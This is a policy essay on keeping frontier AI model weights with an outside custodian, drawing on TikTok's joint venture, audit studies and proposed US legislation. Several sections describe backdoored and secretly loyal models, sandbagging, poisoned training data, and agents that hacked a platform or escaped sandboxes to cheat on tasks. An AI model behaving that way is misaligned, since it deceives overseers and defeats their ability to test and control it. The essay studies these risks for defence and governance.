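It is unclear whether the gap is shrinking. Mozilla estimates that the length of the tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Mozilla campaigns for open technology, and such trends rarely continue unchanged. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

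For a custodian, the lead begins when training produces the ability, which can be well before release. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Keeping a model private might also lengthen the lead, because nobody could distill it, but the evidence is mixed. Anthropic warned in September that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos in hacking, as Ruberry reported, although Anthropic had seen no attempts to distill Mythos. Restricted access may still have slowed competitors.

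### What a few months can buy

A temporary lead is most useful against harms that people can prevent once they know about them. Software flaws are the clearest case, because a defender with a stronger model can find and repair them before attackers get a similar model.

Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested what attackers can do once the lead runs out. Firefox's developers publish repairs to the browser's code before users receive the update, and the repairs reveal where the flaws are. GLM 5.3 turned published repairs into working attacks on six versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 each. An attacker with this model could therefore exploit a flaw without having to discover it, provided they acted before users received the update.

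If defenders with a custodian's model fix 15 percent of the remaining serious flaws each month, 52 percent remain after four months. After seven months, about the length of the lead in hacking, 32 percent remain, and after ten months 20 percent. The extra months help only if people also install the repairs. In October 2026, companies disclosed so many critical flaws that the month became known as "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a rush to repair the internet, with emergency security teams under strain. To benefit from finding flaws faster, those teams would also have needed more time or staff to fix them.

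Starting custody before training would make such a lead easier to protect. The custodian would have controlled every exit from one site since before the weights existed, so the inspector would not have to search 50 sites for old copies. Sending the model to outside test laboratories and cloud companies would soon put copies at many sites again, so inspectors should come to the model where possible. The developer's older models would still be outside the arrangement, and the developer could build a rival model from them.

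Limits on computing power would address risks that custody cannot, because they make it harder to rebuild a model or run a stolen one on a large scale. One server can run a copy, but a criminal who wants thousands of copies working at once needs far more chips. Most of those chips are in the United States, which has received 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, compared with about 10 percent for China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

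But that advantage erodes quickly. The same newsletter reports that the computing power added each quarter doubles every nine months. If this continued for two years, a country receiving a tenth of the new chips would then add almost two-thirds as much computing power each quarter as the whole world adds today. A government would have to keep revising any limit, and better algorithms would weaken it further.

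Custody is probably most useful when a few insiders have taken control of the developer and want to use its best model for a sudden attack or to seize power. They would need the model immediately. A model from six months ago might not be good enough, and rebuilding the current one would require many chips and the help of colleagues, some of whom might object. Even a short delay could give courts, employees or other companies time to respond.

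Custody's value against a reckless developer depends on who controls the chips. A custodian could stop the developer from rushing out a particular model, but a developer with its own data centres could train a replacement. Custody would only delay the problem unless it covered all of the developer's large training runs. Even then, another developer might build a model with the same abilities a few months later.

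Custody cannot permanently keep a well-funded foreign government from having a model as good as today's best, because that government is likely to get one eventually through its own research or distillation, if not through theft. But custody can deny it the newest model for a while, which could matter in a crisis or a race to repair military networks.

Delay helps least when defenses take a long time to build. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a six-month delay would be enough to tighten controls on some materials, but probably not to develop and distribute vaccines. Once an open-weight model with the same ability appeared, the custodian's copy would no longer be the main danger.

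## What changes when the asset is a general-purpose model instead of a recommender?

A custodian that holds the only copy of a model still needs someone to find out how the model behaves in use. TikTok's recommender only ranks videos, so an inspector mainly has to check whether the ranking favours some subjects or opinions over others. A general-purpose model writes software, gives scientific advice and operates other programs, so its inspector has to find out what the model can do, what it will do when asked, and whether either changes in circumstances nobody has thought to test.

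### Measuring a slant in the feed

Researchers can test a recommender from outside with "sock puppets", software-run accounts that imitate people with particular interests. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, opened 21 such accounts a week in New York, Texas and Georgia. Most of the accounts first watched up to 400 videos that favoured one party, then spent six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. Three language models classified transcripts of the recommended videos by majority vote.

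Accounts that started with Republican videos received almost 12 percent more content aligned with their own party than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5 percent more content from the other side, much of it hostile. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the researchers' later write-up, reports that Democratic accounts saw attacks on their own party 14.2 percent of the time, compared with 5.8 percent for Republican accounts.

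The researchers measured a slant but could not identify its cause. Differences in likes, comments, shares and follower counts did not explain it, but the researchers could not adjust for how long real viewers watch each video, because TikTok does not publish watch times. The starting videos also differed, since the Republican channels belonged more often to independent creators and the Democratic ones to officeholders. ByteDance owned the app at the time, but the result does not show whether anyone there intended the slant.

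Such findings also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) repeated sock-puppet tests from more than three years earlier, and the repeat took about nine person-months. Following an account had the strongest effect on the feed in one of the original studies, but the time spent watching a video had the strongest effect in the repeat. Part of this change may be measurement error, because records the researchers later obtained from TikTok suggested that the recommender had ignored some of the bots' likes and follows. Choosing a different measure could also produce completely different findings from the same data.

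Claims that TikTok hid criticism of China are harder still to judge. *Information manipulation on TikTok and its relation to American users' beliefs* (2025) compared search results from 24 new accounts on each of TikTok, Instagram and YouTube. The accounts posed as American 16-year-olds and searched for "Uyghur", "Xinjiang", "Tibet" and "Tiananmen". TikTok returned far less content critical of the Chinese government than the other two. It also returned a high proportion of videos favourable to the government, even though users engaged more with the critical ones. But search results are weak evidence about the feed, and critics of China may post more on other platforms.

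Some of these researchers belong to the Network Contagion Research Institute, which made similar claims in 2024 that TikTok forcefully denied to the broadcaster KQED. In 2023, the institute had also compared hashtag counts on TikTok and Instagram. Reason's *The Big Flaws in That Study Suggesting That China Manipulates TikTok Topics* relays a Cato Institute writer's complaint that this comparison contained two basic errors. A hashtag count also depends on what users post, as well as on what the app promotes.

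After the joint venture took over in January 2026, users complained that the app was suppressing videos about immigration raids and Jeffrey Epstein. *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?*, published in Good Authority by eight academics, reports that posts on these subjects fell almost to zero on 25 January, but so did posts about recipes and the Oscars, which fits the company's explanation of an outage. The academics could not rule out subtler changes. One of them, Benjamin Guinaudeau, told NPR that such changes are nearly impossible to detect without more data, according to NHPR's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026).

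A standard formula shows why. Suppose a researcher wants an 80 percent chance of noticing that a subject's share of the feed has changed, and accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. The number of videos needed from before the change, and again from after it, is roughly

*n* = 16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the subject's average share and *d* is the size of the change. A drop from 10 percent to 8 percent requires about 3,300 videos each time. A drop from 10 percent to 9.8 percent requires about 360,000. Real audits need more, because the videos in one account's feed tend to resemble each other.

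TikTok's servers can record every video that the app shows to every user, so an inspector inside the joint venture would not need sock puppets. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have the venture admit independent researchers and publish the terms of its licence. Researchers with access to those records could measure a slant mostly by counting, but they would still need the code and the settings to explain it.

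### The limits of testing a general-purpose model

Tests of a general-purpose model provide evidence only about requests similar to those tested. If *n* randomly chosen requests produce no harmful answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. After 10,000 tests with no harmful answers, the rate could therefore be as high as about 0.03 percent, or 300 harmful answers a day for a service that answers a million requests daily.

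Even this modest assurance holds only if the test requests resemble users' actual requests. Someone who wants to hide a harmful behaviour can create a "backdoor" by tying the behaviour to a condition that testers are unlikely to try. For example, a coding model might write insecure software only for one company, or only when a request contains a certain phrase. If the phrase is any four words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10¹⁶ possibilities, and testing them all at a million per second would take more than 300 years.

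A backdoor in a general-purpose model might need to work only once, for one user. A recommender could have a backdoor too, but the backdoor could only reorder videos. To sway public opinion, it would have to do so for a great many people, and a full record of what they saw would then show the change.

### Would retraining clean a model?

TikTok's answer to doubts about the old recommender is to retrain it on American data. The equivalent for a general-purpose model would be to give the weights to a new operator, which would train them further on data it trusts.

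As with rare subjects in TikTok's feed, further training may not remove a backdoor that someone planted earlier. If none of the new examples contains the backdoor's trigger, the hidden behaviour causes no errors for training to correct. The behaviour may still fade by accident as other weights change.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in large language models and then tried to remove them with standard safety methods. They trained the models on human ratings, on examples of good behaviour, and on inputs designed to provoke the bad behaviour. The backdoors survived all three methods, and the last taught the models to conceal them better. Because the researchers planted the backdoors deliberately, the result is better evidence about a dishonest developer or insider than about accidental faults.

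Training a model on different data can weaken a planted behaviour. *Backdoor4Good* (2026) describes conditional behaviours that researchers planted for useful purposes, such as safety controls, before training the models further. The behaviours often survived training on general instructions, which resembled the data used to plant them, but training on computer code, which was less similar, weakened some of them. A new operator that did not know what behaviour it was looking for could not tell whether it had chosen the right data.

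Training a new model from random weights would remove anything hidden in the old weights, but it would cost as much as building the original model. It would also fail if the problem lay in the training data. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) cites an experiment in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor during initial training, in models with up to 13 billion parameters. An operator that reused the developer's data could therefore plant the same backdoor again.

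### How often do auditors find planted behaviours?

If inspectors cannot rely on retraining, they have to find hidden behaviours first. Researchers have tested this by planting behaviours in models and asking auditors to find them without knowing what was planted. The results vary widely with the design of the test. In one early contest in 2025, three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective.

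*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the contest harder. "Sandbagging" means performing worse on a test than the model could, which might lead an inspector to approve a dangerous model. A team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. The other three had odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives. The auditors spent 160 person-hours questioning the models and reading their internal activity, and wrongly flagged all three harmless models as sandbagging. They then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models.

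*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI auditor to repeat the exercise many times. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. One behaviour, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in discussions of policy, is close to what US officials feared from TikTok. The auditor had ten guesses per model and succeeded if any was right.

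Lamerton and Roger's own experiment gave models a more specific loyalty, training them to encourage violence and other extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views favouring that politician. The models did so in about 70 percent of conversations that met this condition and at most 2.5 percent of similar conversations that did not. The auditors tested the models with fixed sets of prompts and were given varying amounts of information in advance.

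| Experiment | What the auditors had | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | Questions and the models' internal activity | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Taylor and colleagues | The same, plus permission to train the models | 2 of 5 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Ordinary chat | 35.5% of attempts |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat and the most effective extra tool | 58% |
| Lamerton and Roger | Fixed prompts, without the politician's name | 0% |
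| Lamerton and Roger | Fixed prompts, with the politician's name | 0–17%, depending on the model and method |

The most effective tool in *AuditBench* used a second model to write many text fragments for the suspect model to continue. It worked more than 80 percent of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. No tool helped much on models that had learned from example conversations and then had the strongest training against confessing. The average success rate on those models was 22 percent.

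These figures probably understate what a good inspector could do now. The auditor in *AuditBench* was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and it wrote only a limited amount before guessing. On the other hand, the researchers planted each behaviour with brief extra training, which may leave clearer traces than a behaviour that develops gradually. A real inspector would also not know whether there was anything to find. Taylor and colleagues' auditors mostly erred by flagging models that had nothing to find, and a custodian that withdrew good models on such evidence would soon lose its customers' trust.

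Lamerton and Roger had more success with the training data than with the finished model. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate random samples of 100 training conversations for signs of concern. It detected poisoning even when only about 3 percent of the data was poisoned, or about three conversations per sample, though with more false alarms than at higher concentrations. If 250 documents in a billion were poisoned, a sample of 100 would almost certainly contain none of them, and the monitor would have to read the whole collection.

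It may be practical to have a monitor model read all the training data. For models of equal size, training on a piece of text takes about three times as much computing as reading it, so a monitor one hundredth the size of the new model could read all the data for about 0.3 percent of the computing needed for training. The monitor could still miss poison that looks innocent, and Lamerton and Roger cite experiments in which models acquired traits from harmless-seeming data. Even so, an inspector can search the data without having to guess the trigger, which is a further reason for a custodian to hold the data.

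### Updates and safety work

TikTok's recommender needs fresh viewing records to stay useful, and the joint venture can collect those from its own users. A general-purpose model depends more on its developer's research. If the developer's staff stopped work on the day of a handover, the model would still run, but it could get information about later events and software only through a search tool. Competitors' models would keep improving. If open-weight models trail the best proprietary ones by about four months, as Epoch AI estimates, anyone could download an equally capable model about four months after the handover.

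The model's safeguards would also become less effective over time, because users keep finding new ways around them. Fixing a weakness often requires retraining the model. An operator without the researchers to do that would have to choose between running a model with known weaknesses and withdrawing it.

Much safety research also requires more access than a customer gets. In Taylor and colleagues' experiment, the only method that reliably ended the sandbagging was to train the models on one correct answer from the test they were sandbagging. Training them on other tasks did not work, so the method required both the ability to change the weights and a good guess about which tasks were affected. It also sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it.

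The evidence that inspectors need to see inside a model is less consistent. In *AuditBench*, tools that read or altered the model's internal activity generally did worse than the best tools that worked only with text. But some of those text tools relied on access that ordinary customers often lack, such as the ability to make the model continue raw text outside the normal chat format.

A ban on cooperation like the one in the 2024 Act would also hinder investigations of a model's failures. After a series of incidents with AI agents, METR called for investigations into the agents' "motives" and how training had produced them, The Decoder reported. Investigators would need the training records and probably the help of the people who designed the training. Strict separation could therefore make a model less safe, even if it kept the developer's influence out.

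The four-party design would reduce the conflict by letting the developer's researchers work in the custodian's rooms, but waiting for approvals would still slow them down. If finding a fault takes 20 consecutive experiments and each waits a day for approval, the repair is delayed by almost three weeks. The custodian could approve a whole class of experiments in advance, but it would then know less about each one. A developer could also use safety research as an excuse for access, describing the training needed to plant a backdoor as a repair. Inspectors would need to keep a copy of the model from before each change and compare it with the changed version.

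### When the model works against its confinement

So far the custodian's opponents have all been people. But in July 2026, agents at OpenAI coordinated a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face that lasted several days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has reported similar cases in which agents escaped from closed environments to cheat on tasks.

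Cheating on a task is less alarming than trying to escape permanently, but it can require many of the same skills. A recommender poses neither risk because it only outputs rankings. The custodian of a frontier model has to plan for an asset that can look for flaws in the software around it, write code to exploit them, or send plausible messages to staff.

Some of the defences against thieves work here too. A limit on outgoing data slows the removal of weights whether a person or a model is sending them. A rule that servers may send data only in reply to a request is harder to keep, because an agent has to contact websites and run programs to be useful. The custodian could keep the rule by having the server with the weights return only text, while a second machine outside the protected area carried out the actions the text requested. The custodian would then have to decide what the second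 machine was allowed to do and watch it closely.

The custodian should also avoid using the model to review its own access logs or write the software that secures it, even though a capable model already on site would be convenient. A model with a hidden behaviour might overlook the log entries that matter or leave a flaw in the software. Using another developer's model for these jobs would reduce the risk, unless both models had learned the same behaviour from shared data.

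### Logging and refusing requests

In one respect, a general-purpose model is easier to control than a feed. Each video in a slanted feed may be acceptable on its own, so there is nothing to block, and the harm appears only across thousands of recommendations. But a person who wants dangerous help from a hosted model usually has to ask for it in words. The operator can examine the request, refuse it, record it and close the account. It can also check the answer before sending it.

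These checks have to handle a very large number of requests. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day, of which 100 are seriously dangerous. A filter that catches 95 percent of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest would flag 95 dangerous requests and about 100,000 harmless ones. A second filter with the same accuracy, applied only to those flagged requests, would flag about 90 dangerous ones and 100 harmless ones, few enough for people to read. This assumes the two filters' errors are independent, which is optimistic if both were trained on similar examples.

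A careful user can also split a dangerous project into questions that each look harmless, and spread them across several accounts. The operator would have to connect the questions to notice the pattern.

Logs can also help inspectors find hidden loyalties. Lamerton and Roger's auditors found nothing until they knew which politician the model favoured, and not much even then. But if a former employee later named the politician, inspectors could search months of stored conversations for answers that had helped that person, including conversations no auditor would have thought to stage. For this, the custodian would have to keep a large archive of what people had asked in confidence, which would be a tempting target for spies, as TikTok's user data was.

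## Who could order such custody, and who could be trusted with it?

A custodian that held the only copy of a frontier model, along with months of its users' private conversations, would be powerful. No US official clearly has the authority to appoint one for an American-owned developer. TikTok was an easier case because its owner was Chinese, and most of the government's relevant powers depend on a foreign connection.

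### Whom existing powers reach

CFIUS can review a foreign investor's purchase of control over an American company. In 2018 Congress extended this authority to some minority investments in companies that have critical technology or sensitive personal data. The committee can attach conditions to a deal. If a foreign state's wealth fund wanted a large stake in an American developer, CFIUS could require the developer to keep its weights where the fund's staff could not reach them. But the conditions have to address a risk that the investment creates, so CFIUS could not use the deal to restrain the developer's own engineers. A developer that disliked the conditions could also turn down the money.

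The 2024 Act names ByteDance and TikTok, and lets the President add other apps under foreign-adversary control. It covers only apps with more than a million monthly users who can see what other users post. It therefore might not cover a Chinese chatbot whose users talk only to the model, and it does not cover an American developer.

Export controls restrict what leaves the country and some transfers inside it, because showing controlled technology to a foreign employee counts as exporting it to that person's country. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended these controls to the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would withdraw the rule. Under a newer rule, companies have needed a licence since 19 November 2026 for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according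 to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The newer rule closes a gap that had let Chinese developers rent chips they could not import. It does not apply to an American developer training a model in Texas for its own use.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 applies to American companies even if they have no foreign ties. It allows the President to make a company accept government contracts for national defence and fulfil them before its other work. It also allows the government to demand information. In 2023, President Biden issued an order that used this power to make developers report who owned and possessed the weights of their largest models and how they protected them. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

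A defence contract could probably get the government a copy of a model, or priority in using it. It is less clear that one could keep the developer away from its own copy. The Defense Production Act of 1950 originally let the President requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 without relying on any statute, the Supreme Court made him give them back. Congress must also keep renewing most of the Act, which makes it a poor basis for a lasting arrangement.

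The government therefore has little power to order custody for a developer whose owners, data centres and customers are all American. It could make custody a condition of its own contracts, just as it requires foreign-owned defence contractors to accept outside managers, but a developer could refuse by giving up the government's business. Congress would have to pass a new law to impose custody on a developer that refused.

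### Speech and property

A developer would probably challenge such a law under the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Nobody reads weights to exchange ideas, so the argument for protecting them is weaker. But a developer could also argue that it expresses its views through the answers it trains a model to give.

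*TikTok v. Garland* only partly helps the government. The D.C. Circuit had assumed that the Act must pass strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a law affecting speech, and held that it did. The Supreme Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied. It used a milder test because the Act did not depend on what anyone said on TikTok. Under that test, a law must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The justices also warned that their analysis was narrow, given the new technology and the little time they had.

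Congress could draft a custody law to qualify for the same test, for example by applying it to every model above a certain level of hacking ability. But the Court upheld the TikTok law because China might gain access to Americans' data. That concern would not justify taking weights from an American company, so the government would have to prove a different danger.

It would also have to limit the custodian's discretion. If officials could withhold a model because they disliked its answers about an election, they would be acting as censors. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that approved films, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly and face prompt review by a judge. A custodian that only checks for the required approvals would raise fewer problems, but whoever gives them would need clear standards.

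The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. The D.C. Circuit rejected TikTok's claim under this clause because the Act left ByteDance free to sell TikTok, and the Supreme Court did not consider the issue. A law that moved a developer's model weights into someone else's custody would be more vulnerable to such a claim.

The closest precedent is *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). A federal program to support raisin prices required growers to hand part of their crop to a reserve, though they kept a right to any profit from its sale. The Supreme Court held that this was a taking despite the growers' remaining financial interest. A developer forced to give up its weights but allowed to keep the income could make the same argument.

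The government's best answer is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticides. The Court held that trade secrets are property, but that a company has no claim if it hands them over knowing how the government may use them, in exchange for permission to sell a dangerous product. In *Horne*, the Court later refused to extend this reasoning to raisins, which are harmless. Much would therefore depend on whether a court considered a frontier model dangerous. A law that covered only future training runs would be legally safer, since developers would know the terms before they spent the money.

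Losing on this point would not make custody illegal, but it would require the government to pay the market value of what it took. For a leading model, that could be many times the roughly $200 million it cost to train.

### What Congress and the companies propose

Current proposals would give outsiders more power to test and stop models, but would leave the weights with the developer.

The White House began with a voluntary agreement. Six companies signed it in September 2026, promising internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was considering whether to make it binding. A White House task force has since told developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

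Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive asked for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, mandatory testing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and measures to pace the most advanced models. Under the speed limit, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. The government could also block training, internal use or release. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and likely to help authoritarian states.

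Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supported the evaluators and the power to block. He called the wait a good first step but recommended a longer one, because his group estimates from its model that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. A custodian could enforce such a wait by refusing to unlock the new model for research until it ended. Amodei does not suggest this, so evaluators would have to detect a company that started early.

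Three detailed bills are now before Congress or in draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them and rates the SAFE AI Act as the strongest. That bill's three sponsors, one of them a Republican, had published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). An earlier, simpler bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

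| Proposal | Who would examine the model | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company and its auditors | The company |
| Amodei's outline | Government or licensed testers, and evaluators inside the company | The government, before training, internal use or release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary, who could also issue emergency orders |
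| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | The government, by refusing a licence for release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organizations | The government, if the model is dangerous |
| "Kill switch" bill | Not its main subject | Homeland Security, in certain emergencies |

Other efforts stop at a similar point. *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a leading Senate Democrat's principles, which centre on testing. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on a Senate draft that would create a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models, but would override state AI laws. California's year-old law on frontier AI, examined in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), is mainly about transparency.

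Custody is probably missing because it is harder on everyone than testing, which needs no vault, raises fewer questions about taking property, and already has the support of some developers. But every power in the table's last column is a power to give orders that the developer's own staff would have to carry out.

David Sacks, co-chair of the President's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that help the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but small ones cannot (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He prefers to rely on product liability, under which people harmed by a product can sue its maker (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

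Anthropic's lobbying gives the charge some support. A confidential draft bill from the company, leaked in October, would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than before to stop a dangerous model. Amodei's November outline asks for more than the draft did. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also wants states to remain free to set stricter rules and companies to remain liable for carelessness. A company trying only to protect itself would be unlikely to ask for those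 provisions.

Sacks's point about fixed costs applies more strongly to custody. If a guarded site cost $200 million a year, it would take 1 percent of revenue from a developer that earned $20 billion and all of it from one that earned $200 million. Congress could exempt small developers, but safety advocates worry about small models too, especially those that anyone can download and alter. Custody also cannot cover a model whose weights are public, so a custody law would have to forbid open release above some level of ability. Publishers of open models would have a better free-speech argument than most against that ban.

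### Five candidate custodians

Oracle is well qualified to inspect TikTok, but it is also TikTok's host and a shareholder, which gives it a conflict of interest. Every likely custodian of model weights has the same problem.

| Candidate | Competence | Main conflict of interest | Harm if it abuses or loses the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | Runs secure data centres and has the chips | Often owns part of a developer or builds rival models | Could run thousands of copies at once; a thief might find several developers' models there |
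| Investor consortium | Can raise money and hire managers | Earns more when people use the model more | Could favour companies it owns; might not notice a theft without a contractor's help |
| Government agency | Guards secrets and can prosecute thieves | Wants the model for intelligence, policing and war | Could use the model against opponents; foreign spies already target it |
| Non-profit trustee | Need not profit from the model | Depends on donors, some of them from the AI industry | Could give in quietly to pressure; a small staff would struggle against state spies |
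| International body | Could reassure rival governments | Its members compete with each other | A member's spy could pass the model to a rival state |

A large cloud company could start soonest because it already holds many models. But Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, Microsoft owns one in OpenAI, and Google trains its own Gemini models. A cloud company that held a rival's weights could study them or find reasons to delay an update. It would also have enough chips to make extensive use of a model if it decided to break the rules.

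Several of TikTok's new investors have similar conflicts. In January 2025, OpenAI named Oracle and MGX among the first investors in Stargate, its data-centre venture. MGX had bought into OpenAI and its competitor xAI in 2024. Anthropic said that MGX and Dragoneer helped lead its February 2026 funding round, and Dragoneer's partners control one of the TikTok joint venture's smaller shareholders. If these investors owned a custodian, they could profit from holding back one developer's model while another's went on sale.

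Government agencies have guarded dangerous information for longer than anyone else. The Energy Department's laboratories protect nuclear weapon designs, and one of them, Los Alamos, has run an OpenAI model on a classified network. But the National Security Agency lost control of some of its hacking tools, which a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published in 2017. Attackers soon used one of them in WannaCry, malware that disrupted British hospitals. An agency that stored frontier models would also be tempted to use them, and its secrecy rules would make such use hard to discover.

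A non-profit trustee would have the least reason to want the model used, but it could yield under pressure. In November 2023, the non-profit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The board had legal authority but no physical control of the weights. Holding the keys to the weights might have given it more leverage, although it would not have stopped the staff from leaving and building another model.

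International custody has a partial precedent in nuclear fuel. Since 2019, the International Atomic Energy Agency has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, so that countries can buy fuel if their normal supply fails. Uranium is easier to keep track of than model weights, because inspectors can weigh it and see when some is missing. The agency also does not hold the only supply, and Kazakhstan could in principle seize the building. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, according to VandeHei and Allen. Countries would find it much harder to agree on whose soldiers would guard the weights than to agree on that principle.

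None of the five is both competent to protect a model and independent of everyone who wants it. Dividing the work would help. A cloud company or a national laboratory could provide the building, while trustees with no stake in any developer held most of the shares of the key. The company or laboratory would then have the machines but could not start the model alone.

### Would custody spread power or concentrate it?

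The best argument for outside custody is that it works even when the developer disobeys. Suppose a few executives at a developer decide to use an unreleased model to help them seize power. An evaluator in the building might notice and call the authorities, who could get a court order, but the executives would have the model the whole time. If a custodian held the keys, the executives would need the help of people who do not work for them. Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly believe their companies' strongest internal models are already too dangerous to release, so this protection would matter even before a model's release.

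Sceptics can reply that companies nearly always obey court orders, and that evaluators who can report directly to a regulator would provide most of the benefit of custody at much lower risk. This reply is good for ordinary disputes about testing or release dates, but weaker for the rare case where a company openly defies an order, when the damage could be greatest.

The best argument against custody is that it could give one organization control of every leading model. Someone who wanted to control America's frontier models today would have to capture several competing companies, but if a single custodian held them all, capturing it might be enough. A President who could appoint the custodian's managers could deny a model to a newspaper that criticizes the administration, or let a friendly company release its product first. The TikTok deal makes this worry more concrete, since critics allege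 that the administration chose its political supporters as buyers.

Limiting the custodian to refusing improper requests would prevent some abuses, because it could not use a model by itself. But it could still use refusals to harm opponents. Lifland expects disputed judgment calls whenever a government decides whether to block a model, because the science of assessing the risks is so immature. Whoever makes those calls will be able to use that uncertainty to favor friends.

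Splitting the key between countries would make capture harder, but how much harder depends on how many holders each country has and how many must agree to open a model. If any three of five holders can open it and three of them are in the United States, the US government could force those three to cooperate. If only two are American, the three foreign holders could open the model without any American's consent. Requiring four of the five, with three in the United States and two abroad, would prevent either group from opening the model alone. But any two holders could then keep it shut, and losing two shares would lock everyone out permanently. It is also hard to imagine the US government giving two foreigners a veto over an American company's product.

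Theft raises a similar problem of concentration, because storing several developers' models with one custodian could make thefts much rarer but the loss of every model at once far more likely. Suppose five developers each have a 10 percent chance of losing a model to thieves in a given year, while a better-guarded custodian has a 3 percent chance. If the developers store their models separately, the chance that thieves get at least one is about 41 percent, and the chance that they get all five is 1 in 100,000. If the custodian stores all five together, both chances are 3 percent.

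Separate vaults, with different staff and software, would reduce the chance of every model being stolen. They would also cost more, and a flaw in equipment they all used could still expose every model. If the developers kept usable copies, depositing the weights with a custodian could be worse for security than leaving them where they are, because thieves would have another place to steal them from. Each model's yearly chance of theft would rise from 10 percent to nearly 13.

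### The deadline that nobody enforced

Even a well-designed custody law would depend on officials willing to use it. The TikTok law had bipartisan support, and the Supreme Court upheld it unanimously. The President still delayed enforcement well beyond the single extension the law allowed, and the deal closed 368 days after the prohibitions took effect.

In his order of September 2025, President Trump postponed enforcement and told the Justice Department never to penalize anyone for conduct during the delays. He also told the Attorney General to inform the companies that they had not broken the law. Pam Bondi, then the Attorney General, had already sent letters to Apple, Google, Oracle and others. Rozenshtein (2025) reported in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok* that in some of the letters the department said it was "irrevocably relinquishing" its claims.

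Bondi argued that the Act could not interfere with the President's core powers over national security and foreign affairs, so it must contain an unwritten exception for them. Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the department's national security division, answered that Congress has its own power to regulate foreign commerce, and that courts read exceptions into a law only when its text is unclear. He also doubted that the promises would bind a later administration. The government normally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so the companies took a risk by relying on the letters.

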